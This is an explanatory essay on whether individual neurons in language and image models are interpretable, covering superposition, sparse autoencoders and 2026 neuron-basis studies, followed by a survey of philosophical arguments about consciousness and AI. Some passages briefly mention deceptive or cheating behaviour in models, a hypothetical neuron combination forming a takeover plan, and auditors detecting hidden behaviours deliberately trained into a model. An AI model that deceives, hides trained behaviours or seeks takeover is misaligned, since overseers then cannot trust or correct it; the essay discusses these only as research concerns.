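Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had someone rate the neurons of a small language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project to interpret neurons automatically, which could interpret about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure.

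The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than neurons spreads unrelated features over the same neurons. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a scheme in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Four neurons give six pairs, ten give 45, and 1,000 give almost half a million.

The disadvantage is that a cat and rain together activate all four neurons. A chair and whatever neurons 2 and 4 together stand for would too, so the network can't distinguish the two situations. The scheme therefore works only for things that rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret. Neuron 1 is active for cats, chairs and some third thing, and these have nothing else in common.

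Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, while superposition is one possible explanation of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others. Suppose a network with two neurons has only two features to represent. It could represent one by raising both activations, and the other by raising the first and lowering the second. Both neurons would respond to both features, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

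Researchers tried to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the original network's activations after passing them through a larger hidden layer. Training penalises it for using many hidden units at once, as in circuit tracing.

For the four neurons above, an autoencoder could have six hidden units, one for each pair. Each unit has a threshold of 1 and takes input from its two neurons and sends output back to them, all with weights of 1. A cat produces the activations 1, 1, 0 and 0. After subtracting the threshold, the "cat" unit has a total of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while the "chair" unit has 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The other units are also off, so the "cat" unit alone restores the original activations. Researchers can label these hidden units, which they couldn't do with the neurons.

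*Towards Monosemanticity* used an autoencoder to split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and a rater who did not know which was which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that the same method revealed curve detectors that researchers had missed when they examined single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

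The features of large language models were harder to label accurately. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. Astral Codex Ten adds that for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, using these features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

### A cat, a car and the letter V

Cammarata, who had helped to make the cat-and-car neuron famous, published a different interpretation of it on 15 October 2026. He looked again at the pictures that activated the neuron, searching for a single thing they had in common, and noticed that they all contained a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle has a similar outline.

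The new label also fits other pictures. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it. These cases are better evidence for the label than the cats and cars, because anyone can find some similarity among pictures they have already seen.

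It is less obvious, however, how cat legs fit the label. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The two descriptions lead to different predictions, because a detector of V shapes in general should respond to a V cut out of paper, while a detector of pointed cats and cars might not.

Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. He and Olah had thought the network stored information about a car in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to retrieve. He now says that no later neuron reads this combination. His argument relies on the relational view, because it assumes that a pattern of activation represents a car only if the rest of the network uses it as a sign of one.

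He blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's later layers on the network's design. He retrained it with architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions stood for broader categories, so that a single car neuron covered many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated things when they run short of neurons, because the smallest versions should then have had the most confusing neurons.

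This is stronger evidence than the V shape because it tests a prediction of the superposition hypothesis rather than reinterpreting one example. But it covers only one family of image networks, and a language model has far more to represent.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain why neurons still respond to a variety of things. In this account, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated things.

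### What counts as one job?

Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of its neuron "poles" had one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Neurons in modern language models have poles because they work differently from those in the staircase network. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs. The activation rule turns the first sum into a gate, which is close to 0 when that sum is strongly negative. The neuron multiplies the gate by the second sum, which can be positive or negative, so its activation can have either sign. The positive and negative sides are the two poles. Counting them separately makes a high figure easier to reach, because a neuron with unrelated jobs on its two sides counts as two poles with one job each.

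The 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 don't measure the same thing, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the earlier project. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata took a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of them. A sample of that size is accurate to within about four percentage points. Since the model did not change, the increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, looser standards or both.

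Neel Nanda suspects that Cammarata's essay uses too loose a standard for what counts as a single meaning, and he thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. He considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

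The result depends on the criteria researchers use. One of Cammarata's neurons responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it responds to a single subject depends on whether weak activations count and whether steam engines belong to the same subject as the Titanic. He acknowledges this, and replies that the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so calling them related requires a stricter test than a plausible story about how they connect.

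In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, which presented Cammarata's essay to general readers, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagined a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list looks like a jumble until someone notices that Italy produces all six. Ball wanted to show that a network may group things in ways that would not occur to us. But a clever person could find something in common among nearly any six items, so researchers would have to test the label, for example by checking whether Italian tiles activate the neuron more than Spanish ones.

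Cammarata has at least one example that passes this kind of test. He found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some apparently random strings in web addresses and to some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the web addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained "pr" words, so he did not have to stretch the label to include them.

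### Predicting when a neuron fires

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presented more systematic tests. The team, which included Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token.

They first tested how many activations matter. Each time the model ran, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts. This raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, for example, the probability the model typically gave the correct next token would fall from about 13.5% to about 12.8%.

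A neuron that is nearly inactive in one text may be crucial in another, so this result doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. A small rise in loss can also mean a substantial drop in ability. Bushnaq made the same criticism of autoencoders, on the grounds that developers need much more computing power to reduce the loss by even a few percent.

The team then traced, for strong activations, which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for "tornado". Tornadoes occur in Colorado, and the two words share an ending, so one judge might call this an offshoot and another a second meaning. With modes, researchers can report both roles and how much each contributes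 without having to choose between these descriptions. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that had only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
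- It also estimated the neuron's activation for each token where the neuron was strongly active. Using these estimates repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, out of the most that could be repaired.
- It wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easier than it sounds because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder. The last test is more impressive, since a vague description would be little help in writing a passage that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. It shows that the description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but other things might strongly activate it too.

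The descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%. Weaker activations may matter too. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) linked different concepts to different ranges of the same neuron's activation. Changing activations only within one concept's range did much less damage to other concepts than silencing the whole neuron. If this is common, a neuron could have one clear meaning when strongly active and others when weakly active.

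The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for gibberish, for attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, or for patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. People interpret models partly to predict what they will do in unusual situations, so success on ordinary text is not enough. The post does not show that the descriptions fail on such texts, though this would be fairly easy to test.

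### One neuron for two Johns

Most earlier research described a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that is active both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John", although judged by its inputs it combines computer security with the Bible. An automated description based on the texts that activated it had not mentioned the name.

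A neuron in such a model has a fixed list of outgoing weights. The model multiplies the list by the neuron's activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. The John neuron has its effect when its activation is negative. If its weights change the score for "John" by −2 per unit of activation, an activation of −3 raises the score by (−3) × (−2) = 6.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted these outputs with the Jacobian lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

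That figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. A neuron could respond to ten unrelated situations and still pass this test, as long as it added the same thing in all of them. The lens also expresses effects as words, so it may miss effects that no word describes.

It isn't clear that the John neuron has one meaning either. The two Johns share a name, but the model has to treat them differently, and other neurons presumably distinguish them. We might say that the neuron means the word "John", and that the thought of a particular John requires several neurons. A functionalist cannot settle this just by appealing to causal role, because that role includes both causes and effects, and the neuron has two kinds of cause but one kind of effect.

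### Reading one neuron at a time

Neurons can be readable even if the relational view is true. In McClelland's network of Jets and Sharks, a unit stood for Lance only because of its connections, yet we can correctly describe it with the single label "Lance". Similarly, nobody can be a payroll clerk without an employer and colleagues to pay, but we can explain the clerk's job without describing everyone else in the firm.

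Conversely, a part can have a character of its own and still be uninformative when examined alone. A dot in a newspaper photograph has the same shade whatever surrounds it, but we can't tell from one dot whether the picture shows a face. So whether a part gets its meaning from its relations is a separate question from how many parts we must examine to find that meaning.

Researchers can interpret the Colorado neuron individually, but only by looking at its connections to the rest of the model. Removed from the model, it would be a rule for multiplying two sums, like every other neuron of its type. If we gave it the outgoing weights of a neuron for "John" in the same layer, mentions of Colorado would make the model more likely to produce "John". Cammarata has himself come to think of neurons in terms of their effects. In a passage Ball quotes, he writes that a neuron is "less about what it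 sees than about what it does" to the activity coming in.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. That most layers process vectors in much the same way is a simpler explanation than that a neuron's output vector has a meaning independent of the layer receiving it.

The new studies therefore don't count against the relational view, but they provide little support for it either. Neurons of the same type in these models all follow the same activation rule, so almost nothing except their connections distinguishes them, and this would be true even if no single neuron had a clear meaning.

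They bear more directly on holism. If a neuron's role depended heavily on nearly all the other neurons, one sentence would be unlikely to predict its behaviour. A model can do without most of its weaker activations, which suggests that relatively few connections matter in any one text. But different connections may matter in the next text, so a neuron's role over many texts could still involve a large part of the network.

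The results also complicate the idea, encouraged by Clark's microfunctionalism, that a network's units are too small to correspond to anything we would recognise. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks the righteousness people feel when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but most readers will recognise it.

### What neurons do together

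Nanda has another objection that would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list of what each neuron means would not reveal this. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a dangerous combination might involve hundreds of neurons.

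One reply is that a combination matters only if something later in the network responds to it. In the staircase network, the combination of two raised switches matters because the lower hidden unit detects it, and a complete list of units would include that unit. Cammarata also expects each explanation to constrain the others, as answers do in a crossword, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about.

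But neurons can have a joint effect without any further neuron to detect their combination, because they all add to the same running total. Suppose a model has to name the capital of France, and two neurons change the scores of three possible answers:

| Active neurons | "France" | "capital" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron for France | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neuron for capitals | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 3 |

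Neither neuron pushes the output towards "Paris" by itself, but the two together do. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is stored in both neurons and in how their effects add up.

Shone and Dunlap found similar results for real facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. In the example, someone who knew the two labels would not be surprised by "Paris". Nanda worries about cases where the labels give no such hint, and a study of known facts cannot rule those out.

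Other evidence also favours looking at many neurons together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons of AlexNet, an early image network, with its principal components, which are the patterns of activation across many neurons that account for most of the variation. The principal components explained the network more completely, and people found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and that newer designs have neurons with clearer meanings.

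That reply would not work for brains. Researchers at Columbia University analysed recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex and found that most neurons respond to several kinds of information, according to UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile*. Neurons in the areas that first receive sensory signals were more specialised. Elsewhere, one neuron might respond to both an object's colour and its shape, and a group of neurons together could distinguish the two. Some of these neurons may have a single underlying meaning, as the "pr" neuron does, but colour and shape are hard to combine into one.

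Single neurons had mixed results in practical tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chose neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

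Public discussion often overlooked the difference between labelling neurons and understanding a model. Ball compared today's AI to early steam engines, which people used long before thermodynamics explained them. He imagined that with much more advanced interpretability, developers could switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceiving. In his newsletter, he warned that Cammarata might be wrong, but on social media he wrote that it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. Many interpretability researchers were calmer. Newsroom America reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

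Cammarata is more cautious about deception than Ball, who describes parts that developers can switch off. Cammarata thinks "deception" is a useful word to start with, but that deceptive behaviour probably consists of many smaller components that no one will know about without looking inside the model. If he is right, researchers might read every neuron in a model and still not find one that stands for deception.

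## Whether relations can fix what an experience is like

Someone could know what every neuron in a model or a brain does and still not know whether it experiences anything. This is the main difficulty for the strongest relational claim, that relations fix experience as well as meaning. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache, qualia. David Chalmers gave one of the best-known arguments that a brain's organisation determines its qualia. He starts by imagining that a single neuron is replaced with a silicon chip.

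### One neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends the principle that any two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same experiences. A functional organisation specifies how many components a system has, which states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on the system's inputs. It does not specify what the components are made of. It has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thought the level of neurons would probably be enough for brains.

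Suppose he is wrong, and a silicon robot with the same organisation as a conscious person experiences nothing. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into the robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. The person's organisation and behaviour would stay the same throughout, but their experience would have to disappear along the way.

Experience might vanish suddenly. Replacing a single neuron with a chip would then take someone from rich experience to none, and surgeons could switch that person's consciousness on and off by swapping the two back and forth. Chalmers thought this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

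The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, but Joe sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown, and he hears the shouting crowd as a distant rumble. Since his organisation has not changed, he still says that the uniforms are vivid and complains about the noise. Joe is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers found it more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the robot is conscious too.

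John Searle had suggested that someone in Joe's position might know the truth but be unable to express it. Such a person would want to cry out that he was going blind, while his voice calmly reported a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in Joe's brain could hold this new belief, because the remaining neurons work exactly as they did before and the chips surely don't hold it either.

This argument does not rule out that the robot sees blue where the person sees red, because the people in between could have vivid experiences of different colours at every stage. So Chalmers added a second argument, about "dancing" qualia. He considers a series of brains with 10% replaced, 20% replaced, and so on. If red turns into blue over ten steps, at least one step must make a difference large enough to notice. Surgeons build the silicon circuit for that step, install it beside the neurons it duplicates,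 and add a switch between the two. Each time someone flips the switch, the colour the person sees when looking at an apple changes. But the person's organisation stays the same, so they do not notice the change, even if they are staring at the apple.

### Would anyone notice?

Both arguments rely on the premise that rational people who are paying attention can detect large changes in their own experience. Critics can reject this premise because the evidence for it comes from ordinary life, where experience and functioning change together. For example, people who fall asleep also stop responding. In the replacement cases, the chips keep functioning fixed, so the person will give the same reports whatever happens to their experience. Chalmers predicted that if he had the operation, he would report a constant red and become even more convinced of his view, but he would report the same thing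 if his qualia were dancing.

Some people who have lost their sight insist that they can see. Chalmers sets these cases aside because these people, unlike Joe, have impaired reasoning. But the cases still show that people can be badly wrong about their own experience, and nobody knows whether replacing neurons with silicon could cause such errors without impairing reasoning.

The molecules in a living brain change constantly while its neurons keep performing the same functions. Chalmers argued that if we reject the premise and allow that a change of material could alter experience unnoticed, our own qualia might be dancing now. A critic could answer that exchanging one carbon atom for another is a much smaller change than exchanging a cell for a chip, but the critic would then have to explain why the larger change matters.

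Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that experience consists of relations. Chalmers concluded only that, given the laws of nature, the right experience always accompanies the right organisation. He pointed out that this is compatible with some forms of dualism, on which experience is something beyond the physical world.

### A nation that feels pain

In Ned Block's best-known objection to functionalism, the population of China takes over the work of a brain's neurons. People pass radio signals to one another according to simple rules and jointly control a robot body. If organisation is all that matters, the nation as a whole could have a headache, which Block found bizarre. Putnam's rule against counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain would exclude the nation too, but the rule seems to have no justification except the wish to exclude such cases.

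Chalmers answered that it seems just as strange for a mass of neurons to be conscious, and yet it is. He also pointed out that surgeons could replace neurons with tiny people instead of chips, which leads to the same choice between fading and vanishing experience. The first answer shows that the nation might be conscious despite appearances, but it gives no positive reason to think so, whereas each of us knows from our own case that a brain can be conscious. The second answer has a small gap because people are far slower than neurons. No one could switch a group of people into a working brain, so the dancing argument would apply only to a brain slowed down to match.

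### Tomatoes that look like grass

In an older objection, which goes back to John Locke, two people both call tomatoes red and grass green, but tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other. If two such people could have the same organisation, organisation would not determine what colours look like.

Structural theories of experience, like Hayek's, define a colour experience by its place among the others. On these theories, two people whose colour experiences have the same pattern of similarities see the same colours. Defenders can also point out that an undetectable inversion is hard to produce, because it would have to preserve every similarity. The purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue, for example, so someone who saw yellow things as blue and blue things as yellow would disagree with others about which colours are close to white.

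In 2021 the philosophers Sascha Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre proposed a "structural constraint" on theories of the brain, roughly that the activity underlying a range of experiences should have the same structure as the experiences. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and their colleagues apply a similar idea to comparisons between people. They assume only that relations are the part of qualia that experimenters can measure, and leave open whether there is more to qualia.

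### Matching colours without their names

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. No one rated more than 162 pairs, so the team pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time.

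An ordinary comparison would assume that one group's red corresponds to the other's red. To test this, the team removed the colour names and looked for the matching that best preserved the differences within each group. Suppose one group's ratings are 2 for red and orange, 5 for orange and blue, and 6 for red and blue. The other group's ratings for three unlabelled colours are 6 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 5 for A and C. The program subtracts the ratings of corresponding pairs, squares the results and adds them up:

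| Matching | Red and orange | Orange and blue | Red and blue | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red = B, orange = C, blue = A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red = C, orange = B, blue = A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red = A, orange = B, blue = C | 16 | 9 | 1 | 26 |

The first matching is the best of all six. With 93 colours there are far too many matchings to try, so the program started from 200 different points and kept the best result. It could also divide a colour's match among several candidates. Only afterwards did the team put the names back and check how often a colour's match was the same colour. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups:

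| Groups compared | Likeliest match correct | Correct colour among the top three | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

If one typical group saw tomatoes the way the other sees grass, the program should have matched one group's red with the other's green, but it did not. Colour-blind people rated reds and greens as similar, and this seems to have been enough to make the matching with typical people fail, even though the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.66 in one comparison.

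Kawakita and colleagues treat a match between two people's structures as necessary but not sufficient for them to have the same experiences, and conjecture that people whose structures do not match exactly must have different experiences. Requiring an exact match is too strict for their own data, because the two typical groups matched exactly for only about half the colours. Many of the mismatches were close, and some presumably came from noise in the ratings, so the standard needs a margin of error.

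### A language model passes the same test

An earlier study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), applied the method to two OpenAI models from 2023. The models received each colour as a hex code, a string of characters that specifies amounts of red, green and blue, and rated every pair from 0 to 7. The researchers averaged five rounds of answers and compared the result with the average ratings of all the people.

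Matching GPT-4's ratings with those of people with typical colour vision paired 85 of the 93 colours correctly (91.4%). The rate for the older GPT-3.5 was 11.8%. Distances calculated directly from the colour codes gave 5.4%, and a standard formula designed to reflect human vision gave 4.3%, so GPT-4 did not simply subtract one code from another. Matching GPT-4's ratings with those of colour-blind people paired one colour correctly (1.08%).

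GPT-4's score shows that a system without eyes can reproduce the structure of human colour judgements. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images matched those judgements slightly less well when it was shown coloured patches. The score does not mean that people resemble GPT-4 more than they resemble each other, because the human comparison used groups of 128, while the comparison with GPT-4 averaged everyone's ratings, which removes much more noise.

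In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen uses this result against the claim that the human study shows we all see the same colours. Allen notes that no one should infer from such a match that a language model has colour experiences. If that is right, a match between two groups of people is not enough to show that their experiences are the same either. Allen also points out that if structure does determine experience, a difference in one colour experience means a difference in all the others, so two people could have completely different colour experiences with the same structure. The matching method would detect someone who saw familiar colours in the wrong places, but not someone whose colours were all different from ours and had the same pattern of similarities.

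A structural theorist can answer that the theory concerns which experiences a conscious being has, not which beings are conscious. This is reasonable but gives up part of the strongest relational claim, because something besides the similarity structure must then explain why there is any experience at all. The theorist will also deny that a complete set of alien colours could differ from another set with all the same relations. Rating experiments cannot test this, because both sets would produce the same ratings.

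The human results also have a more ordinary limit, which is that people may judge similarity partly by what they know about colours and their names. That would help explain why a language model does so well. However, Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that research with children, whose language is more limited, still suggests colour experience may be more universal than researchers had believed. Another limit is that the adult study compared only group averages. If one person in ten saw colours differently, every large group would contain a similar mixture and the groups would still match. The team estimates that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, and told the University of Tokyo that it plans to do this.

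### Does experience need a living body?

Some philosophers think that structure leaves out an intrinsic quality of experience, a worry that Russell's view of physics raised. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a different reason for doubting that the right organisation is enough. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses the term "biological naturalism" for the claim that consciousness requires a living, organic system. If that claim is true, a conscious machine would have to be very different from today's AI.

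People often support this view by saying that simulated water makes nothing wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that the comparison assumes what it is supposed to prove. A simulated calculator does add. If consciousness depends on causal organisation, a computer that has this organisation is conscious, even if we call its program a simulation. They do not claim that every simulation has this organisation, but they ask anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious to identify what it lacks.

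Seth's answer is life. Living neurons feed and repair themselves, and they influence each other through chemicals that no wiring diagram shows, so perhaps no chip could respond exactly as a neuron does. That would not refute Chalmers's principle, which applies only to systems with the same organisation. Mogensen observes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with the possibility that only systems made of neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires. But then life matters only through the interactions among neurons, which a relational theory can include. If life matters even when it makes no difference to these interactions, biological naturalists have to explain why no one would notice the dancing qualia.

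### Three ways to count coins

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, is as relational as functionalism, but different relations count in it. Tononi and his colleagues ask how a system's physical parts constrain one another, while functionalists ask what the system's states do.

Calculating their measure of integration, φ, starts with working out how strongly a system's current state constrains its previous and next states. The next step is to find the cut through the system that makes the least difference to these constraints, and φ measures the difference this cut makes. If unit A sends signals to unit B but B sends none back, cutting off B's influence on A makes no difference, so φ is zero. φ is also zero for any feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output. On their theory, a group of units is conscious only if it has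 loops and its φ is higher than that of any group overlapping with it.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, published in 2023, compares three small circuits that could each operate a tollbooth, opening the gate after eight coins. Each circuit has three on-off units, and each coin moves it one step through a cycle of eight overall states, so the same machine table describes all three. A functionalist who relies on such tables, as Putnam did, would have to say that the three circuits are in the same states.

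But the units are wired differently. A second measure, Φ, adds up all the causes and effects that a system's parts specify within it and the ways these overlap. In corresponding states, Φ is 21.01 for the first circuit and 3.64 for the second. The third circuit has a φ of zero and does not count as a single system, because it breaks up into three smaller ones. According to the theory, the three circuits therefore differ in what they experience, although they count coins equally well.

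The theory also treats a silent unit differently from one that cannot fire. In a network of five units, Φ was 22.26 with the last unit on. It was somewhat lower with that unit off, but fell to 3.35 when the unit was fixed off. The activity at that moment is the same in the last two cases, which differ only in whether the unit could have fired. The theory therefore implies that an almost inactive brain could have a rich experience, as long as its neurons were still able to fire.

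Some evidence from humans fits the theory. Practical measures inspired by it are high in people who are awake and low in people in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia.

### Unfolding a loop

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues argue in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019) that no such evidence can support the theory. Block's machine for telling odd from even shows why. We can build it from the staircase network by feeding the lamp's output back into one of the switches. The lamp is then on whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, the lamp is on, on and then off.

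We can get the same answers without the loop by using a chain of three copies of the staircase network, with each copy's lamp connected to a switch of the next. Signals then travel only forwards, but a longer series of inputs needs a longer chain. Mathematicians have proved that feedforward networks can imitate a very wide range of looped networks in this way, as closely as one likes, although they often need many more units.

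Suppose surgeons replace the part of someone's brain that processes sound, which is full of loops, with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones. The rest of the brain receives exactly what it did before, so the patient still says the rain sounds like music. Integrated information theory implies that the implant contributes no conscious hearing. Doerig and colleagues describe how to build a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it experiences the smell of ham.

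The argument has four premises:

- Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they ultimately check against people's reports.
- Any looped system has a feedforward equivalent with the same inputs and outputs.
- No experiment can distinguish the two without looking inside them.
- Scientists cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

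Defenders of a theory that requires loops must therefore either accept that feedforward systems can be conscious, which refutes the theory, or deny this without any possible evidence. The same applies to recurrent processing theory, on which people see something consciously only when activity flows back from later to earlier visual areas. Doerig and colleagues explain the findings from sleep and anaesthesia differently. On their account, brains need loops to fit so much processing into a skull, so measures of integration can track consciousness in humans even if consciousness is something other than integration.

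Critics have mostly attacked the premises, and the one about brain activity looks the weakest. Scientists could establish a link between loops and experience in people whose reports they have reason to trust, then apply it where reports are unreliable, much as doctors use a scan to detect a disease they first identified by its symptoms. But the link would come from brains in which loops and reports normally occur together. Separating them would require something like the implant, and the patient would give the same report whichever theory was true.

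*When philosophical nuance matters* notes that both of the criticized theories allow machines to be conscious if they have the right abstract network structure. The theories therefore resemble a more detailed version of functionalism. Kanai and Ma likewise think that inputs and outputs are not enough, because by that standard a giant table listing the right response to every possible input would be equivalent to a person. They want functionalists to consider internal mechanisms too, and to identify those mechanisms by what happens when someone intervenes on them.

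This is a difficulty for functionalists who welcome the unfolding argument. Inner causal roles distinguished them from behaviourists, and a chain of copies does not have the same inner roles as a loop. Doerig and colleagues answer that unfolding preserves some functions. On global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the brain at once, and they show that a feedforward network can make information available in this way. Chalmers's principle does not help decide the matter, because it implies that systems with the same organisation have the same experience but allows that systems with different organisations may too.

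The problem of testing may extend beyond integrated information theory. According to *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), experimenters can refute any theory of consciousness only by finding a mismatch between its predictions and what people report. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) go further in their reply to critics, *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. If experience can vary while every report stays the same, they argue, it has no influence on reports, and we can't trust what people say about it. This is a serious problem for integrated information theory, which starts from what its supporters find in their own experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) nevertheless describes the debate as still open.

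### The same program on different chips

Functionalists hold that a program that gives a computer the right organisation also gives it the corresponding experiences, whatever the hardware. They disagree about which organisation is the right one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that engineers could apparently build the features of a global workspace into conventional computers.

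*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that, on integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a machine's physical connections, not on the program it runs. The theory applies to the circuits that run a language model, so it doesn't matter whether the model's design includes feedback. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue that a computer can reproduce everything another system does without having the same experience. On their view, even a perfect simulation of a human brain would have little or no consciousness if it ran on a conventional computer.

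| | Each neuron replaced by a chip with the same connections | The whole brain simulated on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Same experience | Same experience, if the program reproduces the right organisation |
| Integrated information theory | Same experience, if the chips keep the same physical causes and effects | Little or no experience |
| Biological naturalism | Probably no experience | Probably no experience |

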